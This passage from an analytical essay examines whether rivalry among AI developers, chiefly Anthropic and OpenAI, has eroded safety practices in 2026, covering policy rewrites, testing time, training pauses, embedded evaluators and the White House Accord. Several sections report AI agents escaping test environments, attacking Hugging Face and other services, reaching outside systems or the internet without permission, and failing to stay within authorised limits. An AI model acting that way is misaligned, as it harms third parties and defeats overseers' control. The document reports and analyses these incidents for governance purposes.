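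The attacks by losing teams are more informative, because an experiment with two buttons could not have revealed them. Players in many different groups thought of sabotage, often because they feared living permanently under the winner's rules. However, the game gives every team a score for military and cyber power, which may encourage players to use that power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war between the competitors, and they think an agreement guaranteeing each side's independence would reduce the danger.

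## What developers have done under competitive pressure

In an experiment, researchers can choose the prize and see how close each player is to winning it, but nobody can rerun the real race with fewer competitors. So to judge whether rivalry makes AI companies less careful, we have to compare what they did with what they would probably have done without rivals.

### Telling rivalry from other motives

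A company that shortens its safety tests may fear that a rival will release a model first. It may also want the revenue a few weeks sooner, as even a monopolist would. Its managers may be overconfident, or they may believe that the longer tests weren't finding anything.

If rivalry is the cause, a company should drop precautions as a rival gets close and take more as its own lead grows. It should also accept a restriction more readily when its competitors accept it too. An overconfident company would cut its tests even if its nearest rival were a year behind, and a company that no longer believed the danger was large would stop saying it was.

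A company's statement that it acted because of its rivals is some evidence of competitive pressure, especially if the decision embarrasses the company. It still warrants a little suspicion, because blaming a competitor sounds better than admitting to wanting the money.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

The clearest evidence that rivalry weakens caution is a change Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, set safeguards for each level of danger a model might reach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

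Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change with the familiar argument that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do.

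Anthropic continued to describe the risks as potentially catastrophic after it stopped promising to pause, so overconfidence and a change of mind are poor explanations for that decision. The company also said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, which explains why it rewrote the rules but not why it dropped the promise.

Money is a better explanation, but it is hard to separate from rivalry here. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was less than a quarter of the annual rate OpenAI reached that year, so a long pause could have ruined Anthropic. Its customers would have had to wait for its next model if it had been a monopolist, but they could have gone to OpenAI.

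Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains promises that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| **It has strong evidence that every comparable rival can make such an argument** | To match or exceed their safety, with a delay if necessary |
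| **A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| **A careless rival is close behind** | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

This is how a company would behave in a coordination game. But Anthropic has left itself free to race in the situation described in the last row, where the formal models predict the most danger.

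The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic says, roughly, that a model counts if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research doubles the pace of progress. In July it specified that progress must speed up overall. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but a shortage of chips slowed it back to its original pace, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

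The February rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to set public safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one almost three months early by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Such work is useful and doesn't require a company to slow down.

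### Exceptions for a careless rival

Even before the rewrite, Anthropic had said in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

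Both companies reason that a second unsafe model adds little risk once the first is available. That is plausible for misuse, because if a terrorist can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing to provide them.

A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so may be making a reasonable decision about some dangers, but it is making a bad one if the danger is that developers lose control of their models. If each of two models has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 5.9%, so the second model adds nearly as much risk as the first.

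Neither company has announced using its exception. The clauses are evidence that the companies foresaw pressure to lower their standards and wanted permission to do so, but not that they have lowered them.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, it squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risks into one week, according to the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024). Staff told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

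The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. That suggests OpenAI chose the date with a competitor in mind, but companies in much safer industries also try to spoil each other's announcements.

A year later, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers had days to examine new models, down from months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

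OpenAI's answer is partly fair, since a program can take an hour to run a set of questions that once took people a week. But one person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation speeds up tests that someone has already thought of, but it helps less with unexpected faults, which people find by using a model for a long time.

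The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. It also says that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The report came out three weeks before Anthropic loosened its own framework and months before the summer's incidents, so it doesn't account for either.

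Business Standard reported that Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before Jacob Coxon resigned, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". His complaint fits the theory that rivalry takes resources from safety, but greed alone could explain the underinvestment equally well.

Testing time hasn't fallen steadily since 2023, however. In summer 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, because early evidence suggested that Astra could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems. OpenAI could easily have justified carrying on because the evidence was preliminary, so the delay suggests that it doesn't always put speed first.

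### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company has announced no agreement to do so, and there is no public sign that it has considered one.

The condition may never have been met. OpenAI gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Amodei's forecast at Davos, that AI might surpass people at everything in one or two years, would come close to meeting it if OpenAI believed him. But the rival also has to be ahead, and in early September 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at the top of an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. OpenAI could reasonably say that no other project was about to build artificial general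 intelligence first.

The promise would therefore be easiest to invoke when one developer was far ahead. In a close race, each company can believe it will win, and neither has to help the other. The charter also leaves the details to be settled case by case, so OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor was careful enough to deserve its help.

OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory when it made the promise. It now has investors who hope to profit from its models and would lose heavily if it stopped competing. In 2026 it has kept cutting prices and releasing new models, as an ordinary competitor would. OpenAI has not yet broken the promise, though critics sometimes allege that it has, but nothing in its conduct gives a rival reason to rely on the promise.

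### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work in the second half of 2026, which is the best evidence against the claim that competition always keeps developers from slowing down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the company did not name the other four. The same month, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached outside systems without permission.

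OpenAI immediately stopped some uses of its strongest models. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

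Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused the run in the summer in response to both the attack and early evidence about Astra, which it had not yet released. The pause was therefore partly an attempt to prevent further harm. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it didn't publish the cost.

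At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two companies slowed down at about the same time, but each was dealing with its own incidents. Neither said it had waited for the other, as it would under an agreement.

Anthropic was less frank at first about what had gone wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and not as a sign of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. A company under commercial pressure has a motive to choose the more comfortable explanation of an ambiguous warning, but companies without competitors also play down their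 accidents.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause was broader, covering training and internal use of its strongest models, and lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access.

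These repairs suggest that the pause was more than a public gesture. OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume, and outsiders still can't tell whether the work needed only 11 days or OpenAI thought it couldn't pause any longer.

OpenAI also waited until 23 October to announce that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. A rival that was holding back because OpenAI had paused could have kept doing so throughout those three weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, an agreement would often survive a delay of that length, but only if each company could rely on the other to announce such changes at all.

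### A shelved model and a delayed one

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No customer had used the model, so OpenAI acted before the model could cause harm outside the company.

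*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by 19 November. Customers therefore waited several extra weeks for an improved Astra. OpenAI gave up some sales to correct a dangerous fault if GPT-6.2 keeps within its limits better than GPT-6.1 did, but only postponed the problem if it doesn't.

Anthropic released its own new model, Claude Fable 5.2, at about the same time, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in an initial public offering, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

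Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. He wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before training began.

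Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. These changes take up time that researchers could spend improving the next model. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges.

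Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry, where the typical leading model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. If Anthropic's sales kept growing thirteenfold a year and depended entirely on new models, a six-week delay would leave sales about a quarter lower at any given date. The true loss will probably be much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving Fable 5.2.

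The timing also made the decision easier, because Anthropic had already collected its $81.3 billion and had just released a strong new product. A sceptic would add that the announcement supported Amodei's campaign for a law that would bind his competitors. The delay was still real, but it would have been better evidence of restraint if Anthropic had announced it before the sale of shares, when it had more to lose.

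A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described OpenAI as echoing the call for guardrails. OpenAI did not respond with a delay of its own, and supporting rules does not constrain a company until they are written.

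### Evaluators inside the company

Competitors have been more willing to copy a measure that doesn't slow them down. About five weeks after Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, the company let in a team from METR, the nonprofit he had named as an example. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

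METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, which matters because an evaluator that needs permission to publish may soften its criticism to keep its access. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

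Other evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, and that Anthropic wants them to know nearly as much about its systems as it does.

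Security professionals disagreed about how much this would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He said six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

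He is probably right that they will miss things. But six well-placed people may still be able to answer a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic had really stopped a particular training run, and an agreement between rivals would depend on answers like that.

The evaluators can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. If they object, they can publish their objections, and customers, employees or politicians may then put pressure on the company. OpenAI made a similar promise in September, and by November Mowshowitz was describing its evaluators as "somewhat embedded". In this case, Anthropic's safety practice spread to its closest rival within about two months, which fits Amodei's "race to the top".

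Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### What the White House Accord requires

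Embedded evaluators go further than anything the US government has asked for. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to keep internal controls on its most advanced AI, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the subject. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described the accord as self-policing, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

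No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Under it, auditors cannot stop a training run they find dangerous, and companies that ignore them face no fine. Amodei's proposed law would go much further by letting regulators block both the release of a model and its use inside the company.

The accord also sets no limit on speed, so it leaves the pace of the race unchanged in Gan's model. It does not bind Chinese developers or any American company that might catch up with the six. Its main contribution may be to make outside scrutiny normal. Once every leading company has accepted an auditor in principle, none can claim that its rivals escape inspection altogether, although some could choose more lenient auditors than others.

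Anthropic signed the accord but did not treat it as a reason to stop competing, commenting afterward that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's recent conduct, asks what sort of company Anthropic is. His list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes this remark, $500 billion in deals for computing power and the loosened safety policy.

Amodei answered with a list of his own that includes delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological information very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a great deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Both lists are accurate but incomplete. Anthropic has given up revenue for safety several times, and it has also spent enormous sums to stay ahead of competitors.

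### Whether restraint cost anyone its place

The main acts of restraint since July can be set side by side:

| | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What the main rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's summer pause** | An attack by its agents, and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
| **OpenAI's autumn pause** | A model that got onto the internet | 11 days | Anthropic announced no matching pause |
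| **OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra** | Internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 within eight weeks | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 |
| **Anthropic's training delay** | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence |

OpenAI began both of its pauses after its agents had escaped. The other two decisions came before the models concerned had caused any harm, but after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real organisations. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. We can't know whether either company would have held back a model because of its own test results if none of this had happened.

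All four decisions were unilateral, which counts against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma. But the delays were short, and a company can accept a short delay for selfish reasons. Another attack by its agents could bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its largest customers, so a few weeks of security work may be in its interest even in a race.

OpenAI lost some ground. It was level with Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in early September, but by 19 November GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Fable 5.2 and one point ahead of Google's new Gemini 4 Neon. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were still level. OpenAI's sales also stalled. The pauses may have contributed, since they took about 25 days from the reinforcement learning of its best models. But Mowshowitz also noted unpromising early feedback from GPT-6.2's users, which may have been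 unrelated to the pauses.

Anthropic's record fits the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model that a lead makes a company more careful. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, when it was far behind OpenAI in sales, and delayed its next model in November, when it was ahead in both sales and test scores. But in the nine months between, it had also learned a lot about its models, including that they could break into other organisations' systems, and that alone might have made it more cautious.

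OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain by the size of its lead, because it paused twice while its closest competitor was level with it or gaining. Its managers seem to have thought that another escape would do more harm than a few weeks' delay. They might decide differently if the delay had to last a year.

Amodei has said he will extend Anthropic's delay if he isn't satisfied with its security by January. If OpenAI or Google has taken the lead by then, his decision will be a better test of whether a company will hold back when doing so means giving up first place.
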